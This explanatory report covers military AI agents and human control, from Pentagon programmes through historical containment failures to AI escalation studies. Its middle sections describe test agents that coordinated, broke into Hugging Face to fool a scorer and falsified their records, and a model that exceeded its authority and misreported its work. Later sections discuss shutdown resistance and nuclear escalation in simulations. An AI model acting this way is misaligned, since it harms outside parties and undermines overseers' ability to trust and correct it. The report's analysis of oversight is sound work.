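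In November 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office to follow Trump's September order. The change had nothing to do with superintelligence in the technical sense. UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office* reports that the office's mission, programmes, contracts and calls for proposals continued as before. It still runs GenAI.mil and the Maven targeting system. The visible changes are new signs and systems labels, and a website at SI.mil. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, spoke of moving from prototypes to "sovereign superintelligence", but no such system exists. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, notes that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. The office is separate from the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced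 in October.

### How close this comes to self-direction

No public order or contract calls for a machine that chooses its own goals. According to Tom's Hardware, the Army's plan for ECHOTRIBBLE calls for "Self-Directed Behavior", but this means carrying out a mission with as little supervision as possible. The autonomy is still delegated, as it is in Agent Network, the Marine Corps agents and everything else in the auditors' sample.

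Delegation now covers more than it used to. If an officer tells a general agent to disable an enemy's radar network, the agent has to invent a series of smaller goals that nobody has individually approved, such as getting a password or taking control of a server. Most would be harmless or exactly what the officer wanted, but one might be to shut down a hospital's computers because they are in the way. The officer would not endorse that goal, even though the agent adopted it only to carry out the order.

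An agent is more likely to make a choice its commander would reject during a longer task. If it makes such a choice once in every 10,000 steps on average, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one is about 0.1% in a task of 10 steps and about 39% (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰) in a task of 5,000. Real errors are not independent, and a good agent may notice and correct some of them. But a commander who was happy with the agent's record on short tasks could still be badly surprised by its behaviour on a long one.

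An agent that chose seriously wrong means would usually still not be the self-directed system that people fear. The agent that shut down the hospital's computers would still be trying to disable the radar network, and would have no reason to continue once it had succeeded. The Army also wants ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to delete themselves when they finish. An agent with lasting aims of its own would carry on afterwards, or work against an order to stop. Buying agents for longer missions does not by itself create such aims. They would have to come from the model's training, which is usually done by the company that made it.

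The Army is asking for agents that can spread, stay hidden and work without contacting their operators, because these abilities are useful against an enemy. A misaligned agent would need the same abilities to avoid correction, so the requirements would matter more if an agent had already become misaligned. An agent that cannot copy itself and has to report every hour gives its operators many chances to notice that something is wrong, whatever it is trying to do.

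## Whether control would hold inside a state programme

Armed forces that want AI agents to work alone for long periods need to know how well people can control those agents. Most of the evidence comes from companies. In 2026, OpenAI and other developers disclosed many cases of agents straying from their assigned tasks, but no government seems to have published anything similar about its own agents.

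### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents assigned them began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

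METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the right answer to any task, although early reports said that they wanted to steal the answers to the test. The agents believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had reached each answer, and they broke into Hugging Face's computers mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI was not running such a check.

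The agents were surprisingly well organised. One handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. Many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. They also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the same inquiry for Redwood Research, reports that more than 7% of the records contained some false output, although the examples were all small tests that a reader would easily notice. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer and rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

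OpenAI did not know any of this at the time. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, and a day later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By then the attack had largely ended, partly because many of the agents had stopped running on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish. Nobody tried to stop the agents when the attack was at its height, so it did not test whether people could. OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model that had played the leading role (Fortune, 2026), and there is no public sign that the model resisted.

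OpenAI chose which dates and questions the inquiry would cover and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report discloses any removals important to its conclusions. The investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse the records because there were too many for people to read. They did not examine the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using since May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. They also could not run the main model again to see what it did in quite different situations, which they would have needed to do to find out whether it had a lasting aim.

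The agents pursued a passing score by means that nobody had authorised. The evidence that they had aims of their own would have been much stronger if they had used their access to keep themselves running after the test, or had worked towards the same hidden goal across unrelated tasks, but Greenblatt's summary describes neither. One of the investigators, writing in the blog Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get. The first claim seems right, because hundreds of agents attacked an outside company just to pass a test, and their developer heard about the attack from the news before it knew who was behind it.

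### A faster alarm and a shelved model

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and improved its isolation and monitoring. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September, with the new monitoring in place, an agent in training reached a public chatbot even though OpenAI had meant the agent to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the alarm went off after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

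Fifteen minutes is a great improvement on a week, but the human response was now the slow part, and agents can do a lot in two and a half hours. In July, more than 50 agents had found the main message board and sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had sometimes proceeded without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and given a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The published examples concern false reports about its work and do not show a hidden plan, although the press described the model as deceptive.

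The model was also less likely than earlier ones to give up on a hard task. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and preventing unauthorised actions. OpenAI called the prototype that led the July attack the "highly-persistent internal model". Persistence may cause agents to exceed their authority, since an agent that does not give up will eventually run out of permitted methods, but two cases do not prove it. Such a link would be a problem for the Army, which wants ECHOTRIBBLE's agents to keep going inside an enemy's network with hardly any contact.

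The decision to shelve the model is good evidence that a developer can find a fault in time and accept a delay. Whether the repair will work is less certain. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train it further with rewards for the correct behaviour. That may remove the fault or only teach the model to recognise tests, the problem described earlier. OpenAI has written that the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing at full speed for much longer.

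### What changes when the developer is a state

Outsiders did much to expose the July attack. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it, and researchers from two other organisations then read the agents' reasoning and published what they found. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, The Decoder reports.

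A secret programme would lose most outside help with controlling its AI. If its AI agents broke into a foreign company, officials might deny it, because admitting it would reveal what the programme was doing. Reviewers would need security clearances and could not publish their findings, so researchers elsewhere would not learn from the mistake.

Officials can also use secrecy to hide ordinary carelessness. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while carrying secret equipment, and nine people died. Three of their widows sued the government and asked to see the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this claim without reading it. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained very little about the secret equipment.

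Urgency would make careful testing harder to justify. A company that shelves a model loses sales and perhaps some customers, but a government may believe that it would lose a war if it delayed. The race model described earlier shows how such a belief can lead even a careful competitor to cut precautions. Companies face this pressure too. OpenAI restarted its largest run two days after publishing its report on the Hugging Face attack.

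A government is also harder for outsiders to stop than a company. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general asked a state court to prevent OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. A Florida court could not give such an order to a federal weapons laboratory. Congress could cut off the laboratory's money, but only if enough of its members knew there was a problem. A foreign government could do little except try diplomacy or sabotage.

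States also have advantages. Many defence organisations already run networks with no internet connection, and an agent confined to one would have found it much harder to attack Hugging Face. Governments can vet their staff, require two people to be present for sensitive work and prosecute anyone who ignores the rules. They are also used to giving one officer the authority to act at once. If someone on duty had been able to cut off the agent in September without consulting anyone, the run might have ended within minutes of the alarm.

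How much isolation helps depends on what the agent is for. A research model can stay on a sealed network for months, but an agent that manages a battle needs live sensor data and a way to send orders to units. Adding these connections makes the agent more useful but also gives it more ways to escape.

### When states lost control

Governments' decades of experience managing other dangerous technologies offer some guidance, although none of the cases below involved a machine with aims of its own. If states have trouble containing viruses and stolen programs, which do not plan to escape, they should expect more trouble with a capable system that is looking for ways out.

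The clearest example of a leak is the one that led to WannaCry. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had developed a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to The Washington Post, it used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, apparently after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. On 12 May hackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries before a British security researcher found a way to halt its spread. English hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments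 because of the attack.

The NSA's own discipline was no use once other people had the tool, and a government whose model weights were stolen would be in much the same position. Even if it could shut down its own AI instantly, it could not shut down the stolen copy. The danger might then come from the thief's aims or the model's, but in either case the state programme would have produced the model.

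Stuxnet, by contrast, spread beyond its target without anyone stealing it. It was a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant by changing their speed. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted responsibility. A security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010, and within a few months the software company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, most of them in Iran. Unnamed American officials told the journalist David Sanger that a programming error had let it spread outside Natanz. Analysts point out that its makers had designed later versions to spread more aggressively, so they may have accepted some of this risk.

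The Stuxnet worm escaped containment but did little harm outside Iran. Its makers had programmed it to act only when it found the particular equipment used at Natanz, and to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. These limits held, which is some credit to careful state engineering. They held because a worm of this kind follows the same instructions wherever it goes. A general agent decides what to do partly from what it finds, so its makers cannot check every action beforehand in the same way.

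A far deadlier escape occurred in April 1979, when anthrax spores drifted out of a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and that the next shift started the machinery without knowing it was missing. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons and could not admit what the laboratory was for, so officials blamed infected meat and the KGB seized hospital records.

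President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later, the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the laboratory on the day of the release. The people in charge could have told the city's doctors about the release immediately, but outsiders took 15 years to establish it publicly.

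A state AI programme might well behave more openly than the Soviet army did, especially in a democracy. But officials would have a similar reason to hide an accident from the people who most need to know about it if the programme broke a treaty or if they had denied running it.

### When states kept control

The US Navy's reactor programme is probably the best example of a government handling a dangerous technology well. Its first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea in January 1955. The navy's nuclear ships have since travelled more than 170 million miles, and the navy says none has had a reactor accident. The navy lost two nuclear submarines, the Thresher in 1963 and the Scorpion in 1968, but investigators did not attribute either loss to a reactor accident.

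Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for more than 30 years and personally interviewed the officers who applied to join it. One office is responsible for each reactor from design to disposal, so it cannot pass problems on. The director now serves for eight years, several times as long as many of the managers who ran DARPA's AI work did. The programme keeps its designs secret but lets civilian nuclear regulators with security clearances review them. This suggests that a state can keep some outside scrutiny of secret work if its leaders want it.

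The Soviet navy had the same technology and a much worse record. It rushed to build the submarine K-19 to catch up with the Americans and sent it to sea without a backup cooling system for its reactors. In July 1961, one of the reactors lost its coolant in the North Atlantic. Crew members improvised a new cooling system inside the reactor compartment, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. Military discipline helped save the submarine, but it had not stopped commanders from accepting the vessel in an unsafe condition.

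The American success would also be hard to repeat with AI. Rickover's engineers knew the main ways in which a reactor could fail, and they could measure its temperature, pressure and radiation. Nobody can measure whether a model has the right aims. An AI programme could copy the navy's long appointments and single line of responsibility immediately, but it would still lack the knowledge that made the navy's inspections useful.

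The Manhattan Project had to deal with a possible error in its basic science. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might become hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen. If the reaction produced more energy than it lost, it could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon calculated that this was practically impossible, and others checked again before the first test in July 1945.

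Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report in 1946. They compared the energy that the reactions would add with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation, using assumptions that favoured ignition. Even in the worst case they considered, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

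It is encouraging that people working in secret during a war asked whether their weapon could destroy the world. Established physics gave them a quantity to calculate and a clear standard for safety, which AI developers lack. Even a careful calculation can leave something out. The American Castle Bravo test of March 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because its designers had wrongly thought that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

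### Who would oversee a government system

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October 2026, is the main American body now studying the risks of AI. Despite its name, it deals with all kinds of AI, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it is not a research laboratory. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so it is not independent of the government.

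The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its report to the president should be ready by about 12 February 2027. It has asked the president's science advisers to study three areas, including "model control and accountability", which is the closest it has come to asking whether people can keep control of AI.

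The charter also proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards, Hindustan Times reports. Clayton supported the idea after The New York Times revealed that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He said a company is responsible if its product hacks a website, even if the system acted by itself, according to MeriTalk.

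So far this is only a proposal. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force agreed at its first meeting to develop ways for laboratories to give early warnings, but did not discuss new laws or rules. The task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, has said the government should check companies' safety claims itself, but he opposes a broad slowdown because rival countries would carry on, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Some Democrats in Congress doubt that a temporary task force can replace enforceable rules.

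Published accounts of the charter describe duties for companies and protection for services such as banks, power stations and water supplies. They mention no duty for the Pentagon or an intelligence agency to report incidents involving its own AI. The study of model control could include government systems, since nothing published excludes them and Defense Secretary Hegseth is on the task force. But if a commercial model misbehaved on a classified military network, it is unclear whether the company would be told, or whether anyone would have to inform the task force.

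Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, leads the committee on reporting and response. His job there is to develop the system through which laboratories would warn the government, according to *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, from the Singaporean news channel CNA. In his Pentagon post, he also helps decide which autonomous weapons go ahead. He should understand military AI better than most regulators would, but if the reporting system later covered the Pentagon, he would be overseeing reports about his own department's projects.

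Other recent measures also target actors outside the government's own programmes. On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to deal with misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) adds that the task force will coordinate investigations and advise on laws that support innovation. An independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance with the September accord, iDNES.cz reports, but only companies made commitments under that accord.

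A state project would need its own inspectors, with clearances and the power to halt work. The navy's arrangement with civilian nuclear regulators is a possible model for their reviews, but those regulators can only advise the navy. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, described earlier, goes further by giving a project board the power to refuse a training run. Nothing the Super Intelligence Force has announced would create either form of oversight.

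### How ready governments are to respond

Most work on AI safety tries to prevent a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) found very little about what to do after one, and says that the most relevant research had appeared within the past year. Some of it came from RAND, where in 2025 one team proposed a framework for emergency preparedness that emphasised coordination between organisations, and another argued that governments urgently needed to start planning their response. Both teams were recommending that preparation begin, which suggests that they did not think adequate plans existed.

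The 2026 paper divides the response into two stages. The first is containment, denying the system what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks and electricity. The second is removing the threat before anyone restores those services, in case a hidden copy restarts.

How to contain a system depends on whether it is working against people. If several agents are competing for computing power and accidentally overloading a network, an automatic cut-off may be enough, much as a stock exchange halts trading when prices fall too fast. The paper argues that governments and companies could install such cut-offs now with little political difficulty. A system that is deliberately resisting would adapt to each measure, so officials would need increasingly strong measures and the legal authority to use them. They would start by monitoring more closely and isolating particular machines. At the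 extreme, the government would shut down power supplies and accept terrible damage to prevent something worse.

RAND has also examined some of the extreme options, including shutting down the internet and using a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can destroy electronics. Few leaders would order either without overwhelming evidence that they had to. RAND therefore recommends making food, medicine and electricity supplies more resilient, partly so that officials would be less afraid to use an emergency shutdown.

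The July attack does not fit neatly into either of the paper's categories. Its agents coordinated in a way nobody had planned, which the paper treats as accidental, but they also knowingly broke rules and tried to hide it from the scorer. The attack was also much too small to meet the paper's definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Detection failed first. The paper leaves detection out of its scope, but suggests that a response should still work when detection is poor. That may be true of an automatic cut-off, but a government can't choose which machines to isolate if it doesn't know anything has happened.

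A state has more power to contain an AI system than any company does, because it can order electricity and internet providers to cut off service. But AI systems in its own military might be the hardest to contain. Armed forces build their command networks to survive an attack, with spare generators, backup sites and several ways to communicate. If a misaligned system were running on such a network, turning off the electricity or cutting a cable might not stop it, and the officers who could stop it might be relying on it to defend the country.

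## How the military computers of film compare

Cinema audiences were familiar with the idea of a military computer that nobody can switch off decades before anyone could have built a general AI system. Three American films released between 1970 and 1984 did the most to establish it.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a computer that Dr Charles Forbin designed and sealed inside a mountain. Colossus detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian. The two join forces and fire missiles when people disobey them. Colossus then announces that it will rule the world.

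In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games accidentally connects to WOPR, a computer at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. He starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War, and WOPR shows the officers a simulated Soviet attack that they mistake for a real one. It then tries to launch the American missiles itself, and stops only after working through every strategy and finding that none wins.

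In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that Skynet, an American defence computer, started a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. When the survivors are about to defeat it, Skynet sends a robot back to 1984 to kill their leader's mother.

| | Colossus | WOPR | Skynet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it | A government project under Forbin | The US military, using software by the scientist Stephen Falken | Cyberdyne Systems, a company working for the military |
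| What it was for | Preventing war by controlling the nuclear deterrent | Simulating nuclear wars, and later launching the missiles | Running the country's defences |
| How it came to act against its makers | It decided that ruling people was the way to prevent war | It kept trying to win a game, using real missiles | It became much more intelligent and saw all people as a threat |
| What weapons it held | American nuclear missiles, and Soviet ones through Guardian | American nuclear missiles | American nuclear missiles, and later an army of robots |
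| Why people could not switch it off | Its makers had sealed it in, and it answered resistance with missiles | Officers feared that the missile silos would take a shutdown for the destruction of headquarters and launch | It attacked too quickly; in the 1991 sequel, it attacks because people try to switch it off |

Together, the films cover the three main views about where a dangerous system might come from. Colossus is a state project, and its Soviet counterpart makes the story about a race between states. The military gets Skynet from a company.

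### Waking up and hating people

In the first Terminator film, the soldier says only that Skynet "got smart" and judged everyone a threat. He doesn't describe the popular image of Skynet as a machine that suddenly becomes conscious and hates its makers. The moment of self-awareness comes from the sequel.

The technical argument involves no such awakening. Carlsmith's account of planning implies that a system can plan against its operators without feeling anything. Its abilities may grow gradually from one version to the next, or quickly if AI speeds up its own development, but even a sudden jump in ability would not require a change in consciousness. Someone who waited for a machine to become conscious before worrying could therefore miss the danger.

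Eshelman and Derrick (2015) made a similar point to military readers in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*. They contrasted the "misguided" WOPR with Skynet's "malicious" robots and warned that attributing human motives to machines sells films but could mislead policymakers. They pointed to computer worms such as "I Love You", which caused great damage in 2000 although the software had no emotions or political aims. The comparison is limited because people wrote the worms, sometimes with hostile intent, and a worm cannot think of a new way to reach its goal.

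### Bad goals and off switches

Colossus's tyrannical behaviour follows from its task. In its final broadcast, it points out that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has now done so. Forbin's team gave it a goal and enough weapons to achieve it, but did not rule out dictatorship as a method.

A modern language model would be unlikely to misunderstand its makers this badly, because it has learned what people usually mean from an enormous amount of text. But it could still ignore a limit it understands. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway.

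WOPR is the closest of the three to the real concern because it keeps doing what Falken built it to do, which is play war games and learn how to win them. That goal doesn't distinguish between simulated and real missiles. The July agents were also pursuing a good result in a test, and they broke into a real company to get one.

The film's ending is less realistic. WOPR gives up because it learns from simulations that nobody can win a nuclear war. A system with an achievable goal, such as disabling an enemy's radar, would have no such reason to stop.

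Like the computers in films, a real AI might also resist being switched off, since it cannot achieve its goal while it is off. Eshelman and Derrick quote the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that, without special precautions, a system with goals would resist shutdown, copy itself and acquire resources. He also expected such systems to seek efficiency. Eshelman and Derrick give the example of an AI that turns off a power grid people depend on because the AI doesn't need it at the moment. Omohundro's argument applies best to a system that single-mindedly pursues one goal, and it is still unclear how closely today's models fit that description.

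In two of the films, however, people create much of the problem themselves through decisions that make military sense. Forbin's team protects Colossus from saboteurs so well that the team cannot get in either. In *WarGames*, the silos may launch if they lose contact with headquarters, because otherwise an enemy could disarm the country by destroying one building.

The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and could send launch orders to the country's missiles after an attack had killed its leaders. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, Soviet designers considered making it fully automatic. The version they built left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker.

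### Three false alarms

All three films assume that a government would let a computer launch nuclear weapons. In *WarGames*, officials give a computer control of the launch after a test in which 22% of missile crews fail to turn their keys. Human hesitation, which the officials treat as a fault, has been a safeguard in real false alarms.

On 9 November 1979, someone fed data from a test scenario into the live American warning system, and screens at NORAD and other command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes they concluded that there was no attack.

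In the early hours of 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing erratically, and once again the sensors had detected no missiles. A communications device had been sending routine messages that reported zero missiles, and a faulty chip worth less than a dollar had started replacing some of the zeros with twos. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

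The Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, less than four months after the release of *WarGames*. A new satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the false warnings.

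None of these machines had aims of its own, so the alarms are evidence about human judgement and not about self-directed AI. In all three cases, it helped that people had a second source of information independent of the faulty one. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data into a single assessment might avoid some mistakes, such as the one about sunlight. But if officers saw only the assessment, they would lose that independent check.

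### Who decides on nuclear use

Governments now say that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision. A month later, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

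Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, as having made some commitment of this kind. The commitments make a real Colossus much less likely, but no inspector checks them and a later government could withdraw them. Most also barely cover the computers that supply the information leaders use to decide.

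The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War* describes JADC2, a Pentagon project to connect sensors and weapons across the armed forces and have AI recommend targets. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called JADC2 and the nuclear command system "intertwined". The article also presents a scenario in which JADC2 orders a nuclear strike by itself. Hyten's remark does not support that scenario, because he was describing an exchange of information, not a transfer of authority. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, an enthusiast for military AI who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in 2019 that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause before introducing AI.

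The article's other scenario does not require a machine with authority over nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons, has compared the risk of a "flash war" to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could intervene. If two countries' automated systems did the same, their leaders might be in a serious conventional war before they had decided anything, and would then have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons while under intense pressure.

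### Language models in simulated crises

Since leaders may one day get advice from language models, researchers have tested how the models behave in invented crises. In one of the earliest large experiments, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model act as the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). Each turn, every leader chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to a full nuclear attack. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. They scored a peaceful step as −2, a violent one as 28 and a nuclear one as 60.

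All five models escalated at first, even when no country had attacked another. GPT-3.5 escalated most in the neutral scenario, where its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear attack, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2% of their actions. The figure was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. That version once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack.

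These models are now old, and Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. They also gave some of the countries conflicting goals, which made trouble more likely. Even so, the result for the model without later training suggests that restraint came largely from that training, and further military training might weaken that restraint.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

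At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened the enemy's homeland in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's move with a more violent one. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

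Some of the coverage was confusing because "95%" describes two results. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it both for games in which the two sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, and for games with tactical nuclear use. Counting by player gives a lower figure for tactical use. Each model played 14 leaders, and 12 of Claude's, 11 of Gemini's and 9 of GPT-5.2's used tactical nuclear weapons, or 76% overall.

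The rules encouraged this because the side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A concession therefore usually helped the opponent, and the number of deaths did not affect who won. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and may have caused some of the nuclear use. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

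Payne's most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons far more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used them in only one of its six roles and lost every game against another model. When a scenario set a final turn, it used them in all eight of its roles and won six. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called it safe, perhaps too timid. Payne suspects that training on people's ratings made the model reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI.

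Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington research institute CSIS and the data company Scale AI, tested eight models with multiple-choice questions instead of a contest. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and put each version to every model five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. They chose nuclear threats between 8% and 22% of the time, depending on the model.

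The difference between 95% and 2% is smaller than it looks. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two leaders together made about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the accidents and the way the players provoked each other.

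Jensen and colleagues also found the models unreliable. For 24% of the crisis questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others when only the order of the options changed. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in policy. In the scenario used by *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a strike is always the winning move because the other country cannot retaliate, yet Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended it far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

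In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) warn against using such games to predict how human leaders would behave. Panda and Reddie think the models escalate partly because of the texts they were trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public because deterrence depends on it. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

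None of these experiments produced a Skynet. The models played leaders whose goals the researchers had written, much as WOPR played the game it had been given. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that nobody is "giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is more concerned about models that advise human strategists. A leader who received one of these answers in a real crisis might not know that the same model would have given a different one a minute later.

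### What the films changed

*WarGames* had an unusually direct effect on policy. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its American release. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, a few days later Reagan described the plot to officials and members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought.

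In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive that gave the National Security Agency a leading role in protecting government computers. Congress worried about giving an intelligence agency so much influence over civilian computers, and in 1987 it passed a law that moved part of the work to a civilian agency.

The directive dealt with outsiders breaking into computers, but not with the film's other problem, a computer that pursues its task too far. Officials could confirm the first danger by looking at their own networks, whereas no computer in 1983 could have done what WOPR did.

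Films also affect how people remember real programmes. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* applies the name to Strategic Computing, DARPA's AI programme. The article is right that the programme ended because the technology fell short, not because anyone feared the result. The comparison has some basis in the 1983 plan, where DARPA foresaw completely autonomous vehicles that could carry out attack missions. But DARPA published the plan a year before *The Terminator* appeared, and the proposed electronic assistant for fighter pilots would have left the final decisions to the pilot. The article also imagines the programme's naval planning system being able to launch nuclear weapons, while the software the navy used tracked which ships were ready for duty.

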